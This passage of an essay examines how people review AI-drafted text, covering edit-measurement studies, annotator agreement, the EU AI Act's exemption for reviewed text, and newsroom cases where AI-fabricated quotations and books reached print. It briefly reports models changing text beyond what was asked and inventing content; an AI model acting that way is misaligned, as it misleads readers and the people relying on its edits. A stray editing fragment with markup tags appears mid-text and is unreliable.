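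Single keystrokes mean very little, so the researchers grouped them into 3,941 bursts, starting a new burst when the editor paused for more than two seconds or moved to a different part of the text. They described each burst with twelve features, such as the pause before it, the cursor's direction, the share of deletions and the amount of text changed. An algorithm sorted the bursts into 16 clusters, and the researchers named each cluster after its typical features instead of labelling the bursts one by one. The clusters belong to four families: substitution (30% of bursts), expansion (28%), pruning (23%) and restructuring (19%).

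These data can show changes in how people edit. Among participants with a master's degree or higher, those who knew that an abstract came from AI did less restructuring (down 16 percentage points) and more substitution (up 19 points) than those who didn't. They seem to have swapped phrases where they might otherwise have reworked the text.

However, the cluster names describe only the type of edit, so "phrasal replace" could mean softening "shows" to "suggests" or changing "large" to "big". The pauses are also hard to interpret, because a log records the same gap whether someone is checking a source or taking a break. The median pause before a burst was 34 seconds, with a standard deviation of more than five minutes.

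### Estimates from the final text alone

Teachers and editors often have neither a log nor the first draft. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained EditLens, a model that estimates from the final text alone how heavily AI edited it. They took texts that people wrote before 2022 and had several language models edit them, using 303 different instructions. They then used a formula to score how much each edited text differed from its original, and trained EditLens to predict that score without the original.

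The labels therefore came from a formula, which the researchers checked against human judgement. Three people who often read AI-written text chose the text with more AI editing from each of 100 pairs. When the researchers treated the formula as a fourth judge and ignored ties, agreement was about 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. EditLens sorted texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy.

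When someone reviews an AI draft, a human edits the model's text rather than the reverse. Thai and colleagues tested this case with *Beemo*, a collection of model outputs edited by human experts, and the estimated amount of AI involvement fell after the human edits in 88.9% of documents. That is a good result for a tool built for something else, but it only measures the amount of AI involvement. One of the two formulas they tried also ignores deletions. It counts how many phrases in the edited text closely match a phrase in the original, and after a pure cut all the remaining phrases do, so removing an invented side-effect claim would count as no change.

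### How much of a text is the model's?

The figure for AI's contribution depends heavily on who counts and what they count. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists used an assistant built on Google's Gemini to write a report about the stability of the AMOC, a major system of Atlantic currents. The assistant wrote the first draft, and the report went through 104 versions, including versions of its outline.

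Gemini compared the first full draft with the final report by matching sentences that expressed the same theme. One researcher checked every match and every unmatched sentence and found no mistakes. Of the draft's 131 sentences, 123 had a counterpart in the final report, a "retention" of 93.9%. Of the final report's 288 sentences, 168 had no counterpart in the draft, an "intervention" of 58.3%.

Retention can be high even when scientists change the model's claims. The draft said that scientists had "achieved consensus that the AMOC is weakening" and that human influence was a significant cause. The matching sentence in the final report says that several lines of evidence suggest the currents "may have weakened" since the mid-20th century. Buck and colleagues count this correction among the most consequential in the report, but the sentence still counts as retained.

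The intervention figure is also ambiguous. Buck and colleagues treat sentences with no match in the draft as the scientists' contribution. But the assistant generated about 80% of all revisions, usually on a scientist's instructions, so it probably worded many of those sentences.

By a third estimate, AI contributed 25.4% of the content of the revisions. Gemini produced this estimate too, by dividing the credit for each revision between the humans and the AI. In one case, a scientist supplied the text for a section and asked the assistant to put it into paragraphs. The assistant also renumbered the citations without being asked, and Gemini gave the AI 5% of the credit. Buck and colleagues present these estimates as exploratory and did not validate the model's assessment of its own share.

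Zach, an accounting professor, found a similar gap when he measured an essay he had written with Claude. *Who wrote this?* describes how he saved a numbered copy whenever the text changed hands, 26 in all after the first rough draft. Claude typed about three quarters of the words in the finished essay, but humans caused 87% of the 83 substantive changes. For example, Claude wrote every word of a passage comparing two scholars' views, but only because Zach had named both scholars and asked for the comparison. Zach and Claude coded the changes together, and another person might divide the same history into 60 changes or 120, but the saved copies make a recount possible. The commercial detector Pangram reported 18% AI content in the finished essay, which matches neither count.

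### When two people label the same edit

If two people label the same claims differently, the count of softened claims depends on who labels them. Suppose two people, A and B, independently label 100 claims from AI drafts. Each row shows A's label and each column shows B's.

| | B: kept | B: softened | B: corrected | B: removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: kept** | 56 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
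| **A: softened** | 4 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| **A: corrected** | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| **A: removed** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 56 + 10 + 6 + 8 = 80 claims, or 80%. They would agree on some claims even if they chose labels at random in the same proportions. Each uses "kept" for 60% of claims, so they would both choose it by chance for 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The other three labels add 4%, 1% and 1%, for a total of 42%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.66.

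The overall kappa looks respectable even though all 20 disagreements involve "softened". Treating the other three labels as "not softened" tests agreement on this label alone. The two people still agree on 80 claims, 10 that both marked "softened" and 70 that neither did. But chance agreement is now 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%, and kappa drops to about 0.38. Researchers usually call values between 0.2 and 0.4 "fair", as *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) explains. Anyone who wants to know how often reviewers soften a draft should therefore ask for the kappa for that label.

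Rare labels can mislead in the same way. In *ANLIzing*, two labellers agreed 98.99% of the time on one tag, but their kappa was nearly zero because both hardly ever used it. If two people each mark 5 of 1,000 claims as removed but never choose the same ones, they agree on 99% of the claims without agreeing on any removals.

The figures in the table are made up, but in practice "softened" is likely to cause the most trouble because it is easy to confuse with each of the other labels. When the climate scientists lowered a confidence rating from "medium" to "low", one labeller might see a softened claim and another a corrected rating. If a reviewer cuts the stronger half of a sentence, the edit counts as removing one claim or softening a larger one, depending on whether the labeller treats the sentence as two claims or one. A labeller may also mistake a small hedge for a change of style and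 mark the claim as kept.

Studies of other kinds of revision have had similar problems. In *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022), labellers reached a kappa of only 0.50 after proficient linguists had gone over the labels again, and had no consensus on 1,023 of the 1,601 edits in the "clarity" category. Labellers probably use "clarity" for any edit that improves a sentence, including edits that change what it claims.

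People also disagree about where to edit in the first place. For *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022), editors independently revised the same 64 academic documents. Their agreement on which passages to change was about 0.3, but when they changed the same passage, their labels matched at a rate of about 0.8. The professional writers in Chakrabarty's study showed the reverse pattern. The overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57, and it dropped to 0.23 when the category had to match as well. (These figures measure overlap and make no allowance for chance, so they aren't comparable with kappas.)

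Labellers for *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), a collection of revised student essays, agreed more often when they only separated surface changes from content changes than when they chose among nine purposes. But a log with only those two categories would group a corrected number with a weakened claim, so it is probably better to keep the four labels. For edits that carry two labels, *Making Revisions Understandable* lists suitable measures of agreement, including MASI, which gives partial credit when two people's sets of labels overlap.

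These measures mean little unless the labellers work separately at first. Woo, Yu and Guo (2025), in *Exploring EFL Secondary Students' AI-generated Text Editing While Composition Writing*, sorted 266 edits by Hong Kong students into 15 types. One researcher coded all the screen recordings and a second coded 15% of them, and they report 100% agreement "through discussion and codebook refinement". Discussion is a sensible way to settle the final labels, but the 100% figure doesn't show how often the two disagreed beforehand. Readers need to know that to judge whether a third person would label the edits the same way.

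## The view that a responsible reviewer is enough

Some people think AI-drafted text needs only the oversight a newspaper article gets from its editor, who approves it and then answers for it to the publisher, the public and sometimes a court. Few editors log their decisions claim by claim, and few readers would expect them to. They argue that a named person who can change or reject a text is able to check it, and has a reason to because they could lose their job, their reputation or a lawsuit.

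Newspaper editors have long answered for the agency reports they print, ministers for speeches their staff drafted, and partners in law firms for letters that junior colleagues wrote. On this view, they are just as responsible when a model writes the draft. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller took this position in August 2026 after using AI to write an opinion article for *The Wall Street Journal*. "My name is on the piece," he told a reporter. The newspaper's opinion editor also defended the article, as Tobitt (2026) recounts in *AI in journalism*, a running list of AI controversies in the press.

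Relying on a responsible reviewer also has practical advantages. The reviewer can spend an hour on an accusation and ten seconds on a list of opening hours, and that flexibility is hard to write into a fixed procedure. The arrangement works with any model, so it does not go out of date. It also keeps regulators away from editors' notes, which might reveal a newspaper's sources.

The comparison with older kinds of editing is weaker in one respect, because a model has no job to lose. An editor who trusts a reporter is relying on someone who could be fired for inventing a quotation, and the editor can ring the reporter to ask where a figure came from. If a reviewer asks a model the same question, its answer may be as unreliable as the figure. The reviewer may then be the only person with a reason to get the text right, and has to do some of the checking that the reporter used to do.

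### When the EU waives the label

The European Union has written this view into law. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, applicable since 2 August 2026, normally requires organisations and professionals to disclose the use of AI when they publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Disclosure is not required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility, which means being legally answerable for publishing it.

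The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets this exemption. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A text counts as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, so the rule does not apply to a doctor's reply to a patient. Matters of public interest include politics, public health and consumer safety. The rule covers a newspaper's AI summary of its own article about a town council decision, but not an AI-generated fantasy novel.

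The Commission's definition of human review requires one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at least, check the facts. Its definition of editorial control requires a responsible editor, or a similar body, to actually use the authority to approve, alter or reject the text based on its substance. These definitions are close to the three conditions for meaningful control given earlier.

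A spell-check or grammar check does not qualify. Neither does automated review, quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content, or simply having an editorial policy. In one of the Commission's examples, a second AI system reviews and edits AI-generated articles and a human editor then gives them a superficial grammar check, so the publisher has to label them. The draft about drug X gave the wrong number of patients but had no spelling or grammar mistakes, so a person who checked only those would have approved it.

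The exemption also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. Suppose an editor approves the corrected sentence about drug X, and a model then shortens it to "Fewer patients relapsed on X" for a phone alert. The alert omits the numbers and the uncertainty, and nobody has reviewed its wording. The publisher would have to label it or, presumably, have someone review it. Many newsrooms generate summaries and headlines from finished articles, and under this reading the editor's approval of an article does not cover them.

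Editorial responsibility can belong to an individual, an editorial board or a publishing company, and the public should be able to find out easily who holds it. The responsible party need not be the person who read the text. In another of the Commission's examples, the editor-in-chief controls the article, while the newspaper's publishing company holds the responsibility. This complicates the argument from motive, because if the company stands to lose money, the employee reading the draft feels that risk only as far as its managers pass it on.

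The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). But they are for a missing label, not for a mistake in the text. A publisher that reviews a draft properly and still prints a false claim has not broken Article 50(4), although it may have broken other laws, such as libel law.

### What signatories of the Code promise

Publishers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The final version appeared on 10 June. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had listed 219 organisations as signatories to the section for users of AI systems, including the Lithuanian news sites Delfi and 15min.

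Media companies that follow editorial standards and media regulation may rely on their existing procedures. All other signatories promise to have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. It must also outline the organisation's staff and procedures for review.

A draft that the European Commission (2026) released in March would have required signatories to keep "minimal documentation" demonstrating that their AI-generated texts had been reviewed. Under the final Code, signatories need not document individual reviews, though they may record more if they wish. The draft's list of minimum contents, a responsible person and an overview of procedures, was nearly the same as the final one, and neither item shows that anybody read a particular article. But the draft's wording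 could have allowed an authority to ask for proof that each text was reviewed, while the final wording gives signatories a good reason to refuse.

title if the source had one, and it doesn't.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The European Commission describes the Code on its web page as adding no duties beyond those in the Act. Article 50(4) does not mention records, so a firm duty to keep them would have been hard to reconcile with that aim. Without such a duty, however, the exemption is awkward to enforce. Having a policy is not enough to earn the exemption, but a policy is the main thing a signatory has to produce. An authority that suspected a publisher of approving articles without reading them would have to question staff or look for other evidence, such as saved versions. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that signing does not guarantee compliance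 and that much will depend on how the authorities assess it in practice.

### Authors who answer for everything

Academic journals apply a similar principle to authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has advised since 2023 that a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The human authors are responsible for everything they submit, including passages a model drafted. The committee also expects them to disclose their use of AI, whereas under the EU rule responsibility replaces disclosure.

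Authors are often better placed than editors to check a draft, because they know the work first-hand. But a paper may have a dozen authors, and each may assume that another has compared the draft with the data. The committee asks every author to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that questions about its accuracy are investigated and resolved. An author can honestly promise to do that without having checked every sentence.

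Books have fewer authors, but the same thing can happen even after several rounds of editing. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a book that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum later discovered that 26 of its quotations did not hold up, though an author whose name is on a book about truth has a strong motive to check. The thousands of changes show that people worked hard on the text, but editors have little reason to change a smooth sentence that contains an invented quotation.

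### A newsroom that checks every story

The view looks strongest where the reviewer already knows the material. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes the routine at VG, Norway's largest newspaper. A model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of the roughly 200 articles the paper publishes a day. A second model checks the suggestions, and in October it rejected about one in six across the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

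The journalists judge only a few lines of AI text for each of the 200 articles a day, and they share the work across the newsroom, so careful review is more feasible than it sounds.

Trattner got more detail from Bergens Tidende, a regional daily with the same owner. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and a model writes a short version of each. The paper's development editor estimates that a reporter takes a few seconds to a couple of minutes to check the short version, and that an editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing it by hand takes the reporter three to five minutes. He guesses that one in ten of the model's versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the model missed what the reporter considers the main point. As far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

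These are estimates from someone who helps run the system, and Trattner discloses that both the newspaper and its owner help fund his research centre. The paper's record would also omit any mistake that the reporter, the editor and the readers all missed. But his explanation is plausible. The reporter has just written the story, so a wrong name or a missing point should stand out at once. An office worker who receives a colleague's AI-drafted report has to work out the right answer before checking anything. A rule that makes someone responsible regardless of what they know would treat these two reviewers alike.

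### Two errors that reached readers

Critics object that errors reach print even when an editor is responsible. Two American cases support this objection to different degrees, because their reviews differed greatly.

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer supplement with a reading list that included books that did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to write it. The newspaper had licensed the supplement from King Features, a content distributor owned by Hearst. A spokesman for the newspaper's owner told 404 Media (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*) that nobody at the company had reviewed the supplement. The company had not reviewed earlier King Features supplements either, because it assumed that King Features had its own editorial process.

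The chief executive had the power to change this. She later wrote that when she started in September 2024, she was asked whether to continue with the supplements. She said she "didn't deeply investigate" them and quickly approved the practice to avoid losing revenue. Telander quotes the passage in *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism*. Supporters of the view can fairly reply that no responsible reviewer failed here, because there was no reviewer. But the case shows how easily an organisation can be answerable for a text that nobody in it has read.

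The second case, at the *Sacramento Bee* in California, is harder to explain away. The newspaper's owner, McClatchy, has a tool that rewrites reporters' stories for different audiences. According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, McClatchy emphasises in its description of the tool that humans must review the output before publication. In April 2026, the *Bee* used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against a congressman, and one sentence confused the experiences of different accusers. Setty (2026) reports in *Erroneous AI* that the original story's reporters had reviewed the new version, as company policy required, and missed the mistake.

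A McClatchy executive described the problem differently, saying that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual and that an editor later thought it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a particular statement. Even on that account, the reviewers approved a sentence that an editor soon thought needed changing, in a story where it mattered a great deal who said what.

These reviewers had almost everything this view requires. They knew the reporting and had professional reputations to protect, much like the reporters in Bergen. Setty suggests that the lapse may be due to the extra work, since reporters now have to search the tool's copy for errors they would never have made themselves. Automation bias may have contributed too. Knowing the story well may also have made the error harder to see, because a reader who remembers which woman said what can supply the right meaning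 without noticing that the sentence is wrong.

More than 30 of The Sacramento Bee's 40 journalists have withheld their bylines from stories that the AI tool generated, according to CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026). The newspaper is still answerable for those stories, but they lack the named person on whom this view relies.

Neither case shows how often review fails. Journalists hear about the errors that became scandals, but nobody counts the drafts that an editor fixed. Newspapers also printed false quotations long before language models existed. Experiments that plant known errors in drafts give a better estimate of how many errors a reviewer normally catches.

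### Correction and sanction afterwards

Supporters also reply that no form of control stops every error. When an error gets through, they argue, a responsible person can correct it, apologise and face the consequences, whereas an anonymous website full of unreviewed AI articles has no one to do this.

Sometimes this works well. On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article containing quotations that an AI tool had fabricated. It withdrew the article two days later, and its *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledged that the site had broken its own written policy. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site fired the reporter. The site also changed its guidelines, which Tobitt quotes, so that reporters may no longer use AI to extract or summarise material they attribute to a named source. The *Sun-Times* also said it would require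 its own editors to oversee supplements like the one with the invented books.

Correction can also be slow, even at a newspaper with many editors. On 14 April 2026, *The New York Times* attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, that was an AI-generated summary of his views. The next day, a reader asked the reporter for the quotation's source after failing to find it in his March speeches, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days after the reader's question. The false quotation had also appeared in print, on page A7, as Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes, and updating the web page does not correct the printed copies.

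A reviewer who will suffer if an error comes to light has a reason to be careful before publication, but also a reason to keep quiet about any error afterwards. Tobitt describes a former chief executive of the newspaper group Mediahuis Ireland who noticed in late 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations. He did not correct them, and later admitted that he should have. A journalist from a newspaper he had once edited then found unverifiable quotations in 15 of his 53 blog posts, and Mediahuis suspended him from his fellowship. At the *Sacramento Bee*, someone removed the disputed line, but the paper published no correction, which Setty calls an apparent violation of company policy.

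Whether sanctions make reviewers careful in advance depends on how often anyone gets caught. Suppose one draft in 50 contains a serious error and outsiders notice one in 20 of those errors. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be caught about once in 1,000 drafts. If a proper check takes five minutes, that reviewer saves about 83 hours for each time they are caught. Losing their job would outweigh the time saved, but a mild reprimand might not. Few reviewers would do this calculation, but they would notice that hundreds of unread drafts had caused no trouble.

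Sanctions can also miss the people who set up the review. Fortune (2025) reports that King Features fired the writer of the summer reading list. He deserved some of the blame, but he had no say in whether the *Sun-Times* read its supplements before printing them.

Punishing someone doesn't undo the harm either. An AI-compiled list in McClatchy's *Idaho Statesman* hurt a local brewery, according to The Stranger's *The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI. Their Union Is Pushing Back*. The owner says that sales have been down 20 to 50%, depending on the month, and that people still call every week to ask whether the brewery is open. Other things may have reduced sales too, but a correction would not reach every customer who had already gone elsewhere.

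The brewery's owner and the misquoted politician had reason to complain. Nobody is likely to complain when a summary turns "fewer patients relapsed" into "prevents relapse", because the sentence reads well and few readers will open the trial report. If the reviewer misses an error like that, probably nobody will correct it or be sanctioned for it.

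## The view that the tool and the model must change

Other people doubt that responsibility alone will make anyone catch an error like "prevents relapse". A reviewer in a hurry approves a smooth sentence because approving is easiest, and an unlikely future complaint doesn't change that. These skeptics expect reviewers to edit much less than they are allowed to, however often an employer tells them to be careful. They would rather change what the reviewer receives, by redesigning the tool, improving the model or keeping models out of the drafting.

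### Why people approve

With a long list of suggestions, one click often accepts everything, while each refusal takes a judgement and an action. Even a diligent reviewer may stop checking under those conditions. Suppose checking a suggestion takes one minute and catches four errors out of five, and each missed error later takes up 20 minutes of the reviewer's time. If one suggestion in ten is wrong, 1,000 suggestions contain 100 errors. Checking them all takes 1,000 minutes and saves 1,600 (80 × 20), so it is worthwhile, and 20 errors get through. Now suppose a better model gets only one suggestion in 50 wrong, which makes 20 errors in 1,000. Checking still takes 1,000 minutes but saves only 320 (16 × 20). The reviewer sensibly stops, and all 20 errors get through, as many as before.

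The better model has still saved the reviewer almost 17 hours, and a model that was wrong once in 1,000 suggestions would let only one error through. But the calculation counts only the time the reviewer loses to an error. The harm to a patient who acts on a wrong reply may be far worse than the loss of 20 minutes. Supporters of the responsible reviewer want reviewers to bear more of the consequences, whereas the people in this section want to make checking easier or errors rarer.

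Telling reviewers to be careful changes none of these numbers. Everyone interviewed for Columbia Journalism Review's *How to develop AI guidelines* agreed that a newsroom needs training and some form of oversight as well as a written policy. Training probably helps less than they hope. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which automation bias persisted after people had received training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

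The argument from effort does not fit every case. Ignoring a comment in the margin takes no effort, and people edit a lot when they have a reason to, as the doctors in Zhou and colleagues' study did. The argument is most convincing for finished drafts and for lists with an "accept all" button.

### When a rule protects the system

Green also argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms, such as software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime, can make things worse. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people to recognise and overrule bad output.

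Most of the research Green reviews suggests that people do this badly, following wrong recommendations and overriding right ones. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often disagreed with risk scores, frequently to detain people the software had recommended releasing.

Green also argues that if reviewers can't do the job, the rule gives everyone a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty system because a human will supposedly catch its mistakes, then blame that human when something goes wrong. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The EU's exemption for reviewed text faces a similar objection if publishers use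 it to avoid labelling drafts that nobody has really examined.

Green's evidence applies only partly to drafted text. A drafted claim is easier to check than a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, which a judge cannot look up, at least when the reviewer has the source and time to read it. For example, a reviewer can open a trial report and confirm that it enrolled 120 patients. The evidence is mixed even for predictions, since Green mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. The point about blame applies better, because a manager who gives one person sixty drafts a day determines how carefully that person can read them.

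Green wants to keep human review, but would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could adopt the system. A hospital that followed this principle would test whether its doctors catch errors in drafted replies while working at their normal speed before it bought the software. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides to be trustworthy.

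### Tools that ask for a choice

Designers can make AI text easy to see and easy to refuse. For *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) built an editor that offers help only when the writer clicks a button. A suggestion of at most one sentence or 30 tokens (roughly 20 words) then appears at the cursor in light grey, next to the writer's own black text. The writer can accept it by pressing Tab or ignore it by typing on, so refusing takes no more effort than accepting.

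Zhang and colleagues tested the editor with 176 people, who each wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a writing coach persona. Participants felt less ownership of the text when they had help, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter. Part of that drop may come from the different kinds of text, because everyone wrote the email without AI and the other two with it. For half the participants, the model imitated a sample of their earlier writing. This raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points, but they also put more of the model's text into their own, by about five percentage points. A tool can apparently make people more comfortable with AI text without making them more selective. The experiment measured ownership, effort and quality, but not whether anyone noticed errors.

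Accepted text in this editor turns black, so the writer can no longer see which sentences came from the model. This works for a writer who judged each sentence when it appeared, but less well for one who pressed Tab too quickly or for a colleague who reads the document a week later. A tool could keep the model's text grey until somebody approves the whole document, much as tracked changes stay visible until someone resolves them.

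Some advocates go further and would remove the "accept all" button, so that the reviewer has to decide on every suggestion. The obvious objection is that this would annoy people and that they would soon click without thinking, as they do with cookie notices. Accepting eight suggestions unread would take eight clicks instead of one, perhaps ten seconds in all, while judging them would still take several minutes.

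Defenders of such friction (a step added on purpose to slow a decision) reply that the tool should use it only for the claims that matter. The tool could let the reviewer accept spelling corrections in one batch but ask for a separate decision on "240 patients" and "prevents relapse". Software can find a number easily, but it would have more trouble recognising that "prevents" overstates the evidence. Another approach is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion. Green considers this promising because they can then compare the suggestion with their own decision.

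A stricter tool might leave each sentence of a draft out of the reply until the doctor selects it. Many doctors would find this slower than writing the reply themselves and would stop using drafts. Advocates can accept that result, because a draft that saves time only when the doctor doesn't check it saves only the time that checking would have taken. A company that sells drafting software has less reason to accept doctors abandoning drafts, so a hospital or a regulator would probably have to require the stricter tool.

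### Models that change less

A model can also leave the reviewer less to judge by changing only what the user asked it to change. There are then fewer edits to read, and each is easier to see. Advocates also want the model to mark claims it can't support, so that the reviewer can start with those, and to explain every substantial edit.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules relevant to this. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave and which it also uses in training. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want radical changes, so editing the content would go too far. Similarly, when a user asks Claude to fix a bug in code, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them.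 By the same reasoning, if a user supplied the trial report and asked Claude to polish the summary, Claude would leave "240 patients" alone and add a note that the report gives 120.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, the current version of which it published on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use good judgement where their instructions are silent while remaining faithful to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that limits this judgement, which says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency "by substituting its own judgment". OpenAI gives the example of an angry email that the user might later regret. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its guess as the user's decision. A model asked to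 check the email's spelling could therefore ask whether the user is sure about sending it, but presumably should not quietly make it polite.

The Spec also covers honesty about edits, at least in general terms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and where they are uncertain. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a principle, added in September 2025, that models acting on a user's behalf should favour minimal disruption and disclose anything irreversible. Such actions could include rewriting a file. Mowshowitz points out that the new version lets users override the minimal-disruption principle, which seems reasonable for editing, since some people want a complete rewrite.

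These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI concedes its live models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". It also says that OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed style rules because it wants style to depend more on users' preferences. A user who prefers confident prose may then get it even when the evidence is weak.

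A model that holds back may also leave real faults in the text. Someone who asks for better flow might be glad to have a wrong number corrected, but might never read a note about it. Defenders of restraint reply that a note leaves the decision with the person who knows the subject. If the model is wrong about the number, a silent correction would introduce an error that the author had no reason to look for. This argument is persuasive when there are few notes, but thirty notes on a page bring back the original problem, because the easiest response is to dismiss them all.

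Companies also have a commercial reason to keep such warnings rare. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it advertised fewer unnecessary caveats as an improvement. Users probably did find them tiresome, but a model that has learned to omit needless caveats may also omit some necessary ones.

Marks and explanations can also mislead. A model that doesn't detect an invented reference will not mark it, and the reviewer may assume it is safe. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. A fluent reason for a bad edit could easily have the same effect. Showing the source passage that supports each claim would help more, because the reviewer could compare the two in seconds. But the model must have read the source to do this, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that some models open few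 of the pages they cite.

### Keeping the model out of the drafting

The most drastic remedy is for people to write the text themselves. A writer who has already worked out what to say can judge a proposed change against it, and their own wording stays unless they choose to replace it. Some evidence also suggests that AI drafts lead to more published errors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) reports that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain invented claims. AI may not have caused the whole difference, since newspapers that publish AI articles may also check them less.

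Several American newspapers already refuse AI drafts from outside contributors. After *The Wall Street Journal* defended Stanley Druckenmiller's AI-written article in August 2026, Joshua Benton of the journalism site Nieman Lab asked opinion editors at 24 prominent newspapers whether they would publish such a piece. None of those who replied would, according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which is itself an AI draft that Abu-Fadel edited. Editors who quietly accept such pieces may have been less likely to reply.

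The newspapers set different limits on AI use. The *Los Angeles Times* allows contributors to use AI for research but not to generate text. *USA Today* permits only basic spelling and grammar checks. The *Chicago Tribune*'s editor wants "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans", which seems to rule out even an AI edit of a human draft.

English Wikipedia's volunteer editors adopted a comparable rule in March 2026 that prohibits them from using a language model to generate or rewrite article content. They may still ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use one for a first version of a translation, under separate conditions. The rule includes a warning that a model can go beyond what an editor asked for and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text.

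Writing first doesn't protect anyone from a bad edit. The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment wrote their own proposals and still had to deal with flawed suggestions. The exception for copyediting therefore depends on a careful reviewer, although someone who wrote the original sentence is well placed to notice that its meaning has changed.

Critics of these bans point out that newspapers have long published articles ghostwritten for politicians and executives. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) reports that the *Journal*'s opinion editor said the paper cares more about whether a piece reflects its author's genuine opinion. Helen Jung of *The Oregonian* told Benton that it would be hard to stop ordinary contributors from polishing their work with AI while communications staff write for the powerful, though she still objects to a model producing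 the argument or the draft. Kennedy, in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, instead blames newspapers for accepting ghostwritten pieces. His position is more consistent than banning only AI, but an editor who adopted it would lose many well-known contributors.

Bans are also hard to enforce. The *Denver Post* screens submissions with an AI detector, but its opinion editor is certain that it has unknowingly published AI-written pieces. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* describes a test of 310 guest essays that three leading publications published over one month. The detector Pangram labelled ten as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI, about one in six in total. Pangram's stated false-alarm rate is 0.01%, which would mean almost none among 310 essays. But it may miss a lot of AI text, since it found only 18% AI content in the essay for which Claude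 had typed three quarters of Zach's words.

Contributors rarely disclose their use of AI either. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports a manual check of 100 flagged newspaper articles, of which only five disclosed the use of AI. A ban may therefore mainly restrain honest contributors, who would lose a useful tool while others kept using it.

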